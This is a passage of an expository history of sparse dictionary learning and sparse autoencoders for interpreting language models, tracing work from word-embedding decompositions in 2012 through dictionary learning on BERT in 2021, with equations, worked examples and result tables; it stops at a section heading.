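# The multiple discovery of sparse dictionary methods for neural network features

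## Features, dictionaries and multiple discovery: the background

Sparse dictionary methods rewrite each vector of numbers inside a neural network as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large shared set, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or a royal title. Between 2012 and 2023 several groups applied methods of this kind to language models, first to the vectors that stand for single words and later to the internal states of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. In 2022 and 2023 the work converged on one tool, the sparse autoencoder. Sociologists of science have often read such coincidences as a sign that a discovery was due, given the knowledge and tools of its time. That may be true here, if the idea needed only labour and computing time to carry out, or the discovery may have depended on an insight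 that few people had. Which of these is true also affects what to expect from AI systems that do interpretability research, since labour is what they can most obviously supply.

### Vectors, neurons and features

A language model first turns words into numbers. A word embedding is a fixed vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that a model assigns to a word. Directions among these vectors can carry meaning. In the best-known example, from Mikolov and colleagues, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

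An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. Unlike an embedding, it depends on context. The word "bank" has one embedding but produces different activations in a text about rivers and a text about loans. In many layers, each coordinate of the activation is the output of one neuron. Interpreting the vector neuron by neuron often fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties of the input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

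Directions in activation space may be a better unit than neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that a network represents as such a direction. The direction may coincide with a single neuron, but it usually runs across many. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A 512-dimensional space can fit at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Because the directions are only nearly perpendicular, measuring one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. This interference stays small when only a few features are active at a time.

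Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but Bricken and colleagues show that they can also arise without it. In their example, one neuron is either on or off, and there are four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

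### The dictionary learning problem

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few feature directions. Finding those directions is then a problem that signal processing and neuroscience already had a name for: dictionary learning, or sparse coding. Write $x$ for a data vector with $n$ numbers, and $D$ for the dictionary, a matrix whose $m$ columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are directions of length one. The aim is to write

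$$x \approx D z = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

with most of the coefficients $z_i$ equal to zero. Given many data vectors $x^1, x^2, \dots$, dictionary learning looks for the dictionary and the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_j \left( \lVert x^j - D z^j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z^j_i| \right).$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows with the total size of the coefficients, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise one could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

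A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more directions than the vectors have dimensions ($m > n$). If the directions span the space, infinitely many sets of coefficients reproduce $x$ exactly, because there are $n$ equations and more than $n$ unknowns. Sparsity helps identify the right set. If $x$ has 512 dimensions and only ten coefficients are nonzero, any guess about which ten gives 512 equations in ten unknowns, and a wrong guess will almost never fit. Finding the right ten is still difficult. A dictionary of 4,096 directions has more than $10^{29}$ subsets of ten, too many to check, and the exact problem is NP-hard. The usual workaround is an L1 penalty, which, for a fixed dictionary, turns the search into a convex problem that standard methods can solve. The solutions tend to contain many exact zeros.

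Three directions in a plane are enough to see it work. Place them at 120° to one another:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients does not change the resulting vector. If only the second feature is active, with strength 2, then $x = (-1, \sqrt3)$. The coefficients (0, 2, 0) reproduce this vector, and so do (1, 3, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). Their absolute values add up to 2, 5 and 3, and no other exact solution has a total as low as 2, so the L1 penalty selects the true coefficients. Among exact solutions, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients would instead select (−⅔, 4⁄3, −⅔), which spreads the activity over all three features. The L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficient it keeps. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the minimum of the full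 objective is at (0, 1.9, 0), slightly below the true strength of 2.

In the same example, recovery can fail when two features are active together. If the first two each have strength 1, their sum is the vector $-d_3$, and if negative coefficients are allowed, the sparsest description is a single coefficient of −1 on the third feature, which was not active. Requiring nonnegative coefficients restores the right answer, (1, 1, 0). But if the directions are unknown, even with nonnegative coefficients, recovering them depends on how sparse the features are relative to the number of dimensions. When one feature is active at a time, the data lie on three rays, and plotting them reveals the dictionary. When two of the three are usually active, the data fill the plane, and many other triples of directions would reconstruct them just as well.

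### Two ways to get the coefficients

For a fixed dictionary, one can solve for the coefficients of each data vector separately, by repeated correction. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from $z = 0$ and repeats the step

$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\!\left( z + 2\eta\, D^{\mathsf T}(x - Dz) \right).$$

The bracket compares the part of $x$ still unexplained with every direction in the dictionary and adjusts the coefficients accordingly, with step size $\eta$. The function $S_{\eta\lambda}$ then moves each coefficient towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, or sets it to zero if it was already within that distance. ISTA is simple but slow, and Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, introduced a faster version, FISTA, which became the usual choice. FISTA takes each step from a point extrapolated from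 the last two estimates, and its error is guaranteed to fall as 1/t² in the number of steps t, compared with 1/t for ISTA. Learning the dictionary as well means alternating between solving for the coefficients and adjusting the directions slightly to reduce the error. Each round requires a separate run of the solver for every data vector.

The alternative is to train a network that guesses the coefficients in one pass. This is the sparse autoencoder, a network with one hidden layer that reproduces its own input while few hidden units are active. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

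$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left( W_e (x - b_d) + b_e \right)$$

and the decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d.$$

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the coefficients $f_i(x)$ can't be negative. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_d$ are the dictionary, $W_e$ is the encoder matrix, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets. Gradient descent adjusts all four together to minimise the average of

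$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

This is the dictionary learning objective, except that $z$ is the output of a fixed function instead of being chosen freely. After training, computing the coefficients of a new vector takes one matrix multiplication.

The saving comes with some loss of accuracy. In the plane example, suppose the rows of the encoder matrix are the three directions and the offsets are zero. For the vector with the second feature at strength 2, the encoder computes (−1, 2, −1) and ReLU leaves (0, 2, 0), which is correct. For the vector with the first two features at strength 1, it computes (½, ½, −1) and ReLU leaves (½, ½, 0), which has the right features at half their strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct this result, but the first vector would then give 4 instead of 2. An iterative method avoids this problem because it can go back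 to the unexplained half of the vector. Without the penalty, and with a suitable step size and negative values set to zero, its estimates of the two coefficients are ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on, approaching 1.

A more accurate dictionary learning method may not be better for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods and chose the sparse autoencoder partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the network has no means of reading. A sparse autoencoder closely resembles a layer of the network, so it should have about the same ability to separate superposed features. This argument about what the network could compute is plausible, but it doesn't establish what the network does compute.

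### Where the method came from

Sparse dictionary methods were in use before researchers applied them to language models. In 1996 the psychologists Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to small, oriented, edge-like patches of light. They treated a photograph as a weighted sum of basis functions, another name for dictionary directions, and minimised squared error plus a sparseness penalty. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got similar results. They first ran the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components and checked that it recovered them. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16×16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery in the American northwest. Most of the learned functions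 were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular spatial scale, much like the measured cells.

That run was not overcomplete by pixel count (a patch has 256 pixels), although the algorithm allowed for it. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focuses on the overcomplete case. Olshausen and Field observed that when basis functions overlap, a sparse code uses only those it needs for a given image, so each unit's response is no longer a purely linear function of the input. They did not claim to be alone, even in 1996. Their paper that year cited eight other works with algorithms based on similar principles, all of which they thought might have arrived at similar results.

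Encoders that need little computation have a separate history in machine learning. Lee and colleagues trained networks with sparsity penalties in 2007, and *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) cites Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes, titled "Sparse autoencoder". Makhzani and Frey (2013) dropped the penalty in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*. Their network computes all the hidden values, sets all but the k largest to zero and reconstructs the input from the result. It needs only matrix multiplication and sorting, whereas the classic methods need matrix inversions or decompositions at every update.

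Makhzani and Frey also explained why a single pass can be enough. Let μ be the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two dictionary directions, and let the k active coefficients be positive, with largest value $z_1$ and smallest $z_k$. If $k\mu \le z_k / (2 z_1)$, then the k largest entries of $D^{\mathsf T}x$ belong to the active features, so the first step of an iterative solver finds them. The three directions at 120° have μ = ½, so the condition just holds for one active feature and fails for two. Makhzani and Frey found that when they set k very low from the start, some hidden units were never among the top k and so never learned, so they began with k = 100 and gradually lowered it to 15. They used the method to classify images of handwritten digits and toys. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites it in work on a quite different kind of data.

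### Multiples, singletons and the parts of the idea

The terms for the historical question come from the sociologist Robert Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he defined a multiple as a discovery that scientists make independently of one another. The discoveries need not be simultaneous, so the work of two groups ten years apart can still be a multiple, unless the later group learned the idea from the earlier one. A singleton is a discovery "made only once in the history of science", a phrase from Merton's 1961 paper, as quoted in the University of Turku blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*.

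One also has to say what the discovery was, and here "the idea" of sparse dictionary methods for networks is really a bundle of three components:

- **The decomposition:** the claim that the vectors inside language models split into sparse sums of directions that people can interpret. The algebra was old by 2012, and Bricken and colleagues say plainly that their decomposition "is not new". The discovery, if there was one, is the empirical fact that it works on these vectors.
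- **The rationale:** a reason to expect the decomposition to work before trying it. Superposition is one such reason, because a network that packs many sparse features into fewer dimensions produces exactly the kind of data that dictionary learning assumes.
- **The cheap encoder:** a way to compute the coefficients for billions of vectors without running a solver on each.

A group can have any one of these components without the others. Makhzani and Frey had an encoder that took little compute in 2013 and applied it to images. Someone could find interpretable directions in word embeddings without a theory of why they exist, or have the theory but lack an algorithm efficient enough to use. Two groups may also arrive at one component independently but not another, for instance if both read the same argument for superposition and then separately devise the same encoder. Each component therefore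 needs its own date, rather than a single date for "the idea".

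## From word embeddings to BERT, 2012 to 2021

Researchers in natural language processing were the first to split word vectors into sparse, readable parts. Most wanted better inputs for other programs and had little interest in explaining a particular model. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell began this work in 2012 with *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models Using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*. They factorised a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often words appear together, so that each word's row became a weighted sum of a few shared profiles. These weights served as the word's embedding. They could not be negative, so profiles could not cancel each other, and a word's vector listed only properties that the word has. Samadi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain*, credit Murphy and colleagues with the first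 embedding of this kind.

This method made word vectors from counts. It left open whether vectors already learned by a model, through training that did not encourage interpretability, could be decomposed in the same way.

### Sparse coding of finished vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, took word vectors that other methods had produced and rewrote them as sparse sums. For a vocabulary of $V$ words with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_V$, they minimised

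$$\sum_{i=1}^{V} \left( \lVert x_i - D a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a_i \rVert_1 \right) + \tau \lVert D \rVert_2^2 .$$

This is the ordinary dictionary learning objective with a small change. They added a weak penalty on the dictionary instead of fixing the length of each direction, and tuned $\tau$ so that the lengths came out close to one. The coefficients $a_i$ are the word's new vector.

Plain gradient descent almost never makes a coefficient exactly zero, even with an L1 penalty. Faruqui and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the gradient of the reconstruction error for each coefficient. They set the coefficient to zero whenever that average was no larger than $\lambda$, so only coefficients that made a consistent difference to the reconstruction stayed nonzero.

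They tried this on four sets of vectors, including GloVe and skip-gram, two widely used embeddings with 300 numbers per word. The scores below are averages over seven tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence or sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for.

| Input vectors | Numbers per word | Directions in the dictionary | Zeros in the new vectors | Average score before | Average score after |
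|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 3,000 | 91% | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 3,000 | 92% | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| GC | 50 | 500 | 98% | 61.9 | 67.2 |
| Multilingual | 48 | 960 | 93% | 68.1 | 74.8 |

All four dictionaries were overcomplete, by a factor of ten or twenty. For GloVe, Faruqui and colleagues also varied the dictionary size from one to twenty times the dimension of the input vectors. Average performance rose until the dictionary was ten times that dimension, then began to fall. The gains are some evidence that the new coordinates are useful, but they can't show that the coordinates match real properties of words. Six of the seven tasks used a linear classifier, which can fit more patterns with 3,000 inputs than with 300.

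Faruqui and colleagues were largely aiming for better scores on such tasks. Linguists describe word meaning with discrete classes, and many language-processing programs of the time ran on sparse yes-or-no features that a person could read when something went wrong. Faruqui and colleagues wanted to produce such features automatically. Solving for the best binary code directly is NP-hard, with about 100 million unknowns for 100,000 words and 1,000 directions, so they made a binary version by computing nonnegative coefficients and replacing every nonzero value with 1. Despite this crude step, the binary vectors beat the originals by 4.8 points on average, while the sparse vectors with graded values beat them by 0.6. Which coefficients were nonzero seems to have mattered more than how large they were, at least for these tasks.

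### The word intrusion test

Faruqui and colleagues used the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues had devised in 2009 for topic models, to find out whether people could make sense of the new coordinates. The experimenter picks one coordinate, ranks the vocabulary by its value there, and takes the top four words. A fifth word, the intruder, comes from the bottom half of that ranking but must also be in the top 10% on some other coordinate, so that it doesn't stand out just by being obscure. A judge sees the five words in random order and tries to pick the intruder. In one of their items, "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". The task is easy if the coordinate stands for something recognisable; otherwise the judge can only guess and will be right one time in five.

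Three judges each answered 100 items built from the original vectors and 100 from the sparse ones. Their average accuracy was 57% with the original vectors and 71% with the sparse ones. The highest-ranked words in one of the top coordinates of the original GC vectors were "combat, guard, honor, bow, trim, naval", while those in one from the sparse version were "fracture, breathing, wound, tissue, relief".

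The test became the standard measure in this line of work. It covers only the words that score highest on a coordinate, so a coordinate could pass on its top four words and still be active on hundreds of unrelated ones. People may also find a coordinate coherent even if no model uses it.

### Why an ambiguous word should decompose

None of this explained why word vectors should be sparse sums in the first place. Arora, Li and colleagues offered an explanation in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, a preprint of 2016 that appeared in a journal in 2018. They wanted to know what a single vector represents when a word has several meanings. One of their examples is "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Imagine relabelling every occurrence in the training text with its sense and training the embedding again,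 so that each sense gets a vector of its own. Arora and colleagues claimed that the vector of the ordinary, unlabelled word is close to a weighted sum of these:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3} .$$

They argue that a word's vector mixes its senses because the word's contexts do. Under a simple probabilistic model of how text arises, a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear function of its average context. Suppose that 60% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing, 30% about matches and 10% about fastening. Then the average context of "tie" is 0.6 times the average clothing context, plus 0.3 times the average match context, plus 0.1 times the average fastening context. A linear function preserves weighted sums, so the vector for "tie" is approximately the same weighted sum of the vectors its three senses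 would have as separate words.

Words share senses, or at least topics, which helps identify the parts of a word's vector when only their sum is known. The clothing sense of "tie" should point in roughly the same direction as "blouse" and "trousers". A dictionary that must represent every word with only a few directions each will therefore tend to contain these shared directions. Arora and colleagues learned about 2,000 of them from 300-dimensional vectors, with at most five per word, and called them discourse atoms. The atoms for "tie" pointed to clothing, league seasons, scorelines, electrical wiring and opera singers. The last is plainly wrong, and they acknowledged that the final one or two atoms listed for a word were often mistakes.

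To test the method, the researchers mixed a word's true senses with senses of other words and had the algorithm pick out the true ones. It did about as well as non-native English speakers.

Arora and colleagues described a word's senses as lying in "linear superposition" six years before *Toy Models of Superposition*. The later hypothesis is broader, covering any feature of any input. It also explains why a network would represent more features than it has dimensions by what the network gains from doing so, whereas Arora and colleagues derived the sum of senses from the statistics of text. Still, they already had more features than dimensions, with 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions, and a reason to expect sparse coding to find them. Of the three components set out earlier, the decomposition was therefore in place for word embeddings by 2015, and a partial rationale by 2016.

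### A sparse autoencoder in 2017

The following year, *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the solver with a neural network. A single hidden layer of 1,000 units computed the coefficients in one pass, and a linear decoder rebuilt the input from them. By the definition used here, this was a sparse autoencoder with an overcomplete dictionary. The inputs were 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors (word2vec is the family that skip-gram belongs to) for the 17,000 most frequent English words, with 15,000 used for training and the rest for tuning. Adding random noise to the inputs made the codes 6% sparser at a similar reconstruction error.

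They expected sparsity because of evidence from psychology. In studies, people asked to describe something list a few characteristic properties and rarely mention what it lacks. Someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its large bridges and erratic weather, but not the absence of the Statue of Liberty.

The network's hidden units output values between 0 and 1, because a modified ReLU cut off anything higher. Training minimised three terms:

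$$L = \text{reconstruction error} + \lambda_1 \sum_h \max(0,\ \rho_h - \rho^*)^2 + \lambda_2 \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_h z_h(x)\,\bigl(1 - z_h(x)\bigr).$$

Here $z_h(x)$ is the output of hidden unit $h$ for word vector $x$, $\rho_h$ is the unit's average output over all $N$ words, and $\rho^*$ is the target average, set to 0.15. The second term penalises units whose average output exceeds the target. But with a target of 0.5 and four words, a unit could output 0.5 for every word and incur no penalty. The third term penalises such intermediate outputs. The product $z(1-z)$ is 0.25 when $z$ is 0.5 and zero when $z$ is 0 or 1, so it pushes the unit towards being fully on for two words and off for the other two. Adding this term made the codes 22% sparser for GloVe and 67% sparser for word2vec, at comparable reconstruction error.

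Subramanian and colleagues also tried the L1 penalty, which Bricken and colleagues would use in 2023, and rejected it. To make the top words of each unit equally coherent, they had to raise the penalty so far that reconstruction suffered. They also objected to L1 in principle, because it can penalise an informative code as much as an uninformative one. Suppose a code has two units, each either on or off. If the first unit is off for every word and the second is always on, the code carries no information. If each unit is instead on for half of the words, the total activity is the same, and so is the L1 penalty. With a target of 0.5, the second term of their loss penalises the first code but not the second.

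They ran the word intrusion test on a much larger scale, with 300 randomly chosen coordinates for each of six sets of vectors and three paid crowdworkers per question. The table shows the percentage of intruders that the judges found, next to the 2015 result.

| Test | Original vectors | Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, average over four sets of vectors | 57 | 71 | – |
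| 2017, GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 68.4 |
| 2017, word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 74.8 |

Chance is 20, so the crowdworkers found almost no meaning in the original coordinates. Sparse coding did far worse here than in its inventors' test, where it had scored 71. Much of that drop must come from how the two groups ran the test, since the scores of the original vectors also fell by more than half. Faruqui and colleagues had tested only the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set, while Subramanian and colleagues drew theirs at random.

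The autoencoder's lead of 33 to 40 points within the same test is harder to explain away, but the network and the solver weren't compared on equal terms. Subramanian and colleagues chose the autoencoder's settings with an automatic measure of how well a unit's top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test rewards. They ran sparse coding with settings that Faruqui and colleagues had recommended based on a word similarity task, and with 1,000 directions instead of 3,000. They credited the lead to the network's ability to compute nonlinear functions. The unusual loss and the tuning closer to the test could also account for much of the gap, and they didn't try a solver tuned for coherence, which would have helped separate these explanations.

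The two methods performed about equally well on practical tasks. With GloVe, accuracy at classifying questions was 82.8% for the original vectors, 89.2% for sparse coding and 88.2% for the autoencoder. With word2vec, the autoencoder's vectors were slightly worse than the originals at sentiment analysis. Using 2,000 or more hidden units made the coordinates more coherent but severely reduced performance on other tasks.

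Subramanian and colleagues came closer than anyone before them to treating the method as a way to explain a model's behaviour. Many networks end in a layer that multiplies a final vector by a set of weights to get the probability of each answer. They argued that explaining an answer requires knowing what the coordinates with large weights stand for. At the end of the paper, they said they were now looking at sparsity in several hidden layers of "more sophisticated networks". That would have meant building sparsity into a network. The later use, decomposing a network that someone else has trained, is different but closely related.

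### Putting names to the directions

A learned dictionary comes without labels, so someone has to look at the top words for each direction and decide what they have in common. In *Word Embedding Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) applied nonnegative sparse coding to word2vec vectors and found that many of the directions were near-duplicates. They grouped these by spectral clustering, which sorts items by their similarity to one another, and could then name most of what remained by hand. They wanted to see what word vectors contain and to improve them.

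In the same year, Panigrahi and colleagues avoided the problem with *Word2Sense* by fitting a probabilistic model to text instead of starting from trained vectors. In their model, each coordinate is a sense and each word is a sparse probability distribution over senses. This approach is closer to that of Murphy and colleagues than to the work on trained embeddings. Because they built the model to have readable coordinates, its success is weak evidence about the vectors inside other models.

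*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) took a more direct approach and used words as the dictionary. Templeton, later a lead author on *Towards Monosemanticity*, took 300-dimensional vectors from fastText, another standard embedding, and used the vectors of 3,000 ordinary nouns, verbs and adjectives as directions. An algorithm picked these words one at a time, favouring those that were similar to many others but unlike the ones already chosen. Because the dictionary was fixed in advance, only the coefficients had to be computed, which FISTA did for 30,000 words in a few hours on 32 processors.

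In early trials grammar got mixed up with meaning, and each direction carried a bit of both. Templeton added 11 grammatical directions, one of them the average of all noun vectors, made them perpendicular to one another, and removed their contribution from the 3,000 word directions. A randomly chosen result begins like this:

$$\text{carbon} = 0.79\ \text{nitrogen} - 0.38\ \text{CAPITALIZATION} + 0.30\ \text{fossil} + \dots$$

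Further down the list come "wood", "global", "atoms" and "greenhouse", all with small positive weights.

Templeton wanted classifiers whose reasoning a person could check. A linear classifier for film reviews, trained on these vectors, gave its largest weights to "dreadful", "horrible", "fabulous" and "dull". It was right 87.5% of the time, against 85.4% with the original vectors. The 24th direction by weight, "shall", was the first that made no obvious sense, and it counted towards a positive review. The words that scored highest on it were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so it seems to have tracked a formal, old-fashioned tone. Someone still has to inspect the examples, because a ready-made label like "shall" can mislead.

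Templeton also measured how sparsity affects analogies of the "king" and "queen" type. The original vectors scored 88%. With about 127 nonzero coefficients per word, vectors rebuilt from the sparse code scored 83%, while the code itself scored 50%. The code had kept nearly all the information, but the arithmetic worked less well in the new coordinates. A description of about 20 words is much easier to read than one of 127, but with that few coefficients the rebuilt vectors scored 33% and the code 20%, because much of the information was lost.

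### From words to occurrences

All of these methods dealt with one vector per word, so even a solver that took hours had to run only once over a vocabulary. A transformer computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word at every layer, which leaves many more vectors to decompose. These vectors also reflect the word's context. By the middle layers, the vector for "tie" in a football report should no longer be a mixture of the word's senses.

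Berend used this in *Sparsity Makes Sense* (2020) for word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Berend applied sparse coding with an overcomplete dictionary to the vectors of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Using texts where annotators had marked the senses, Berend measured how strongly each sense was associated with each nonzero coefficient, then gave each new occurrence of a word the sense whose associations best matched its coefficients. The method reached an F-score of 78.8 on five standard benchmarks combined, higher than more complicated systems built for the task. The F-score, or F1, combines precision, the share of positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases found. The method also beat the original dense vectors at tagging parts of speech. By 2020, then, Berend had fitted an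 overcomplete dictionary to a transformer's vectors and shown that the coefficients carry information about meaning, though the work was more concerned with classifying words accurately than with what BERT was doing internally.

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues turned to dictionary learning mainly because of the limits of probing, then the usual way to study transformers. Probing means training a small classifier on a layer's activations to see whether they contain, say, part-of-speech information. Yun and colleagues objected that a probe can only confirm structure the researcher already had in mind, that most probing tasks are too simple to reflect what the model can do, and that it is hard to tell from a probe where the model learns something. Dictionary learning needs no labels, so it might find structure the researcher didn't expect.

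Yun and colleagues started from decompositions of ordinary word vectors, citing the papers by Arora and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. In their example, the vector for "apple" is a sum of five parts. Mobile technology has a weight of 0.22, fruit has 0.16, and desserts and organisms have less. The largest weight, 0.42, is on an unnamed remainder. They proposed that the vector for a word in context can be split up in the same way, and they called the directions that make it up transformer factors.

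They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers of the smaller version of BERT. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to what it received, so the vector at any layer is the running total of everything added so far. A direction that an early layer adds should still be present in later layers, and a shared dictionary makes it possible to follow it. The formal description covers every layer, but the blogger credwood, who adapted the code for other models, reports in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that the researchers collected activations from every other layer. This is consistent with the even-numbered layers in the researchers' examples.

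They used the classic fitting procedure. For each batch of 200 vectors, they ran FISTA to find nonnegative coefficients under an L1 penalty, then took one step to improve the dictionary, giving frequent words less weight so that "the" and "a" wouldn't dominate. They repeated this 200,000 times, processing 40 million vectors in all. The run took about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti, a 2017 graphics card for home computers. It could have been quicker, since they ran FISTA for 1,000 steps each time although it usually converged within 300.

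### What the factors in BERT responded to

To interpret a factor, Yun and colleagues collected the 1,000 vectors at each layer with the largest coefficients for it and read the corresponding words in context. They plotted the average of those coefficients by layer to see where the factor emerged. Factors that peaked in the early layers mostly stood for one sense of one word. Their main example is factor 30. At the input, it was most strongly activated by the word "left" in several senses, including the left hand and the left wing of a party. By layer 4, all of the top examples they show used "left" as a verb, as in "he left the outsiders".

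Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, a collection of texts hand-labeled by part of speech. A logistic regression that used only the value of factor 30 at layer 4 separated "left" as a verb from its other uses with an F1 score of 96.5. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3, and an older type of tagger scored 94.1. This is good evidence that the direction tracks the verb. It is weaker evidence that the method beats supervised training, because the gap between the top two scores is only 0.2 points and the comparison was uneven. Yun and colleagues chose the factor because it appeared to follow this distinction and then fitted the regression to it, while the taggers had learned to label all words.

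Later layers had factors for patterns that run across several words. Factor 13 responded to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 examples at layers 4 and 6 matched that description, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. The researchers hadn't expected BERT to represent this pattern, and a probe would miss this sort of pattern because nobody would have thought to look for it.

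Factor 35 seemed to detect strings of adjectives. Yun and colleagues tested this by editing a sentence about an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", for which the coefficient was 9.5. Replacing the adjectives with other favourable ones gave 9.2, with unfavourable ones 8.2, and with neutral ones such as "natural" and "electronic" 6.2. Masking most of the adjectives gave 5.3, and an unrelated sentence gave 0.0. The factor does follow strings of adjectives, but the drop for neutral words suggests that it also responds to how opinionated they are, which the label leaves out. Editing the input to test a label was an advance on reading top examples, but it shows only what activates a factor, not what BERT then does with it.

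At the highest level, they found one factor for text that repeats itself, whatever the repeated words are, and another for the opening of a biography. To measure how much each word contributed to these factors, they masked random words and fitted a linear model to the resulting coefficients. In the biographies, the name, birth date, family relations and career all contributed.

Yun and colleagues chose and labelled these examples themselves. They reported the percentage of matching examples for ten mid-level factors and gave many more word lists, but they ran no blind test such as word intrusion, so it is hard to say what share of the dictionary was interpretable.

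### Whether the BERT dictionary was overcomplete

What this dictionary can show about superposition depends partly on whether it had more directions than the vectors have dimensions. Yun and colleagues write that the number of directions is "typically" larger, "so that the representation is overcomplete". In 2023, however, Bricken and colleagues described the same work as finding an undercomplete basis of features, one with fewer directions than dimensions.

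The dictionary that Yun and colleagues used was almost certainly undercomplete, with fewer directions than the vectors had dimensions. The online viewer they released with the paper lets visitors look up 532 factors, numbered from 0 to 531, and the vectors of this version of BERT have 768 dimensions. The viewer could in principle show only part of a larger dictionary, but the numbering agrees with Bricken and colleagues, and the remark in the paper reads naturally as a comment on how people usually set up sparse coding.

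With only 532 directions, fewer than BERT's dimensions, the method couldn't find more features than dimensions, no matter how many BERT represents, and the same 532 had to serve every layer Yun and colleagues used. When there are fewer directions than dimensions, and no direction is a combination of the others, at most one set of coefficients can reproduce a given vector exactly. The penalty then no longer has to choose among many exact solutions, as it does with a larger dictionary, and only determines how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list. Yun and colleagues therefore had good evidence that directions in a transformer can be readable, but none on whether those directions outnumber the dimensions. The word "superposition" in their subtitle means a weighted sum. Faruqui and colleagues with word vectors, and Berend with BERT, had used dictionaries with more directions than dimensions,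 but neither set out to test whether a model's features outnumber its dimensions.

### Who took the method up

Samadi and colleagues applied both the 2015 sparse coding method and the 2017 autoencoder to word vectors trained on more than six billion tokens of biomedical text, because doctors need to check a program's grounds for a decision. They had trouble finding enough people with the medical knowledge to take a word intrusion test, so they used a medical thesaurus with 93 groups of related terms. A coordinate scored well if its top words included most of the terms in one group. If a group has 60 terms and 15 of them are among the coordinate's top 60 words, the coordinate scores 25 for that group. They found the sparse vectors far more interpretable than the originals and about as good in practical tasks. Like the earlier work, this was a study of word vectors meant to produce more readable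 inputs.

The BERT paper got some attention when it came out. Synced (2021), a news site that covers AI research, wrote about it on 5 April 2021, about a week after the preprint. Yun and colleagues had also released their code, and they presented the paper in June at DeeLIO, a workshop on natural language processing. Credwood later called the paper the most promising work on the subject so far and started adapting its method to GPT-style models, but lacked even the computing power for those two days on one graphics card.

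The reference lists show that the early papers were only loosely connected. Subramanian et al. cite Murphy et al. and Faruqui et al., but not the preprint by Arora et al., which had been out for more than a year and would have given them a mathematical reason to expect sparse sums. Templeton knew of the autoencoder but used a solver instead. Yun et al. cite the sparse coding papers of 2015, 2018 and 2019. They do not cite Berend, who had fitted a dictionary to BERT the year before, or the autoencoder, which would have let them avoid the 1,000 steps of FISTA.

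## Superposition and the sparse autoencoder, September 2022 to October 2023

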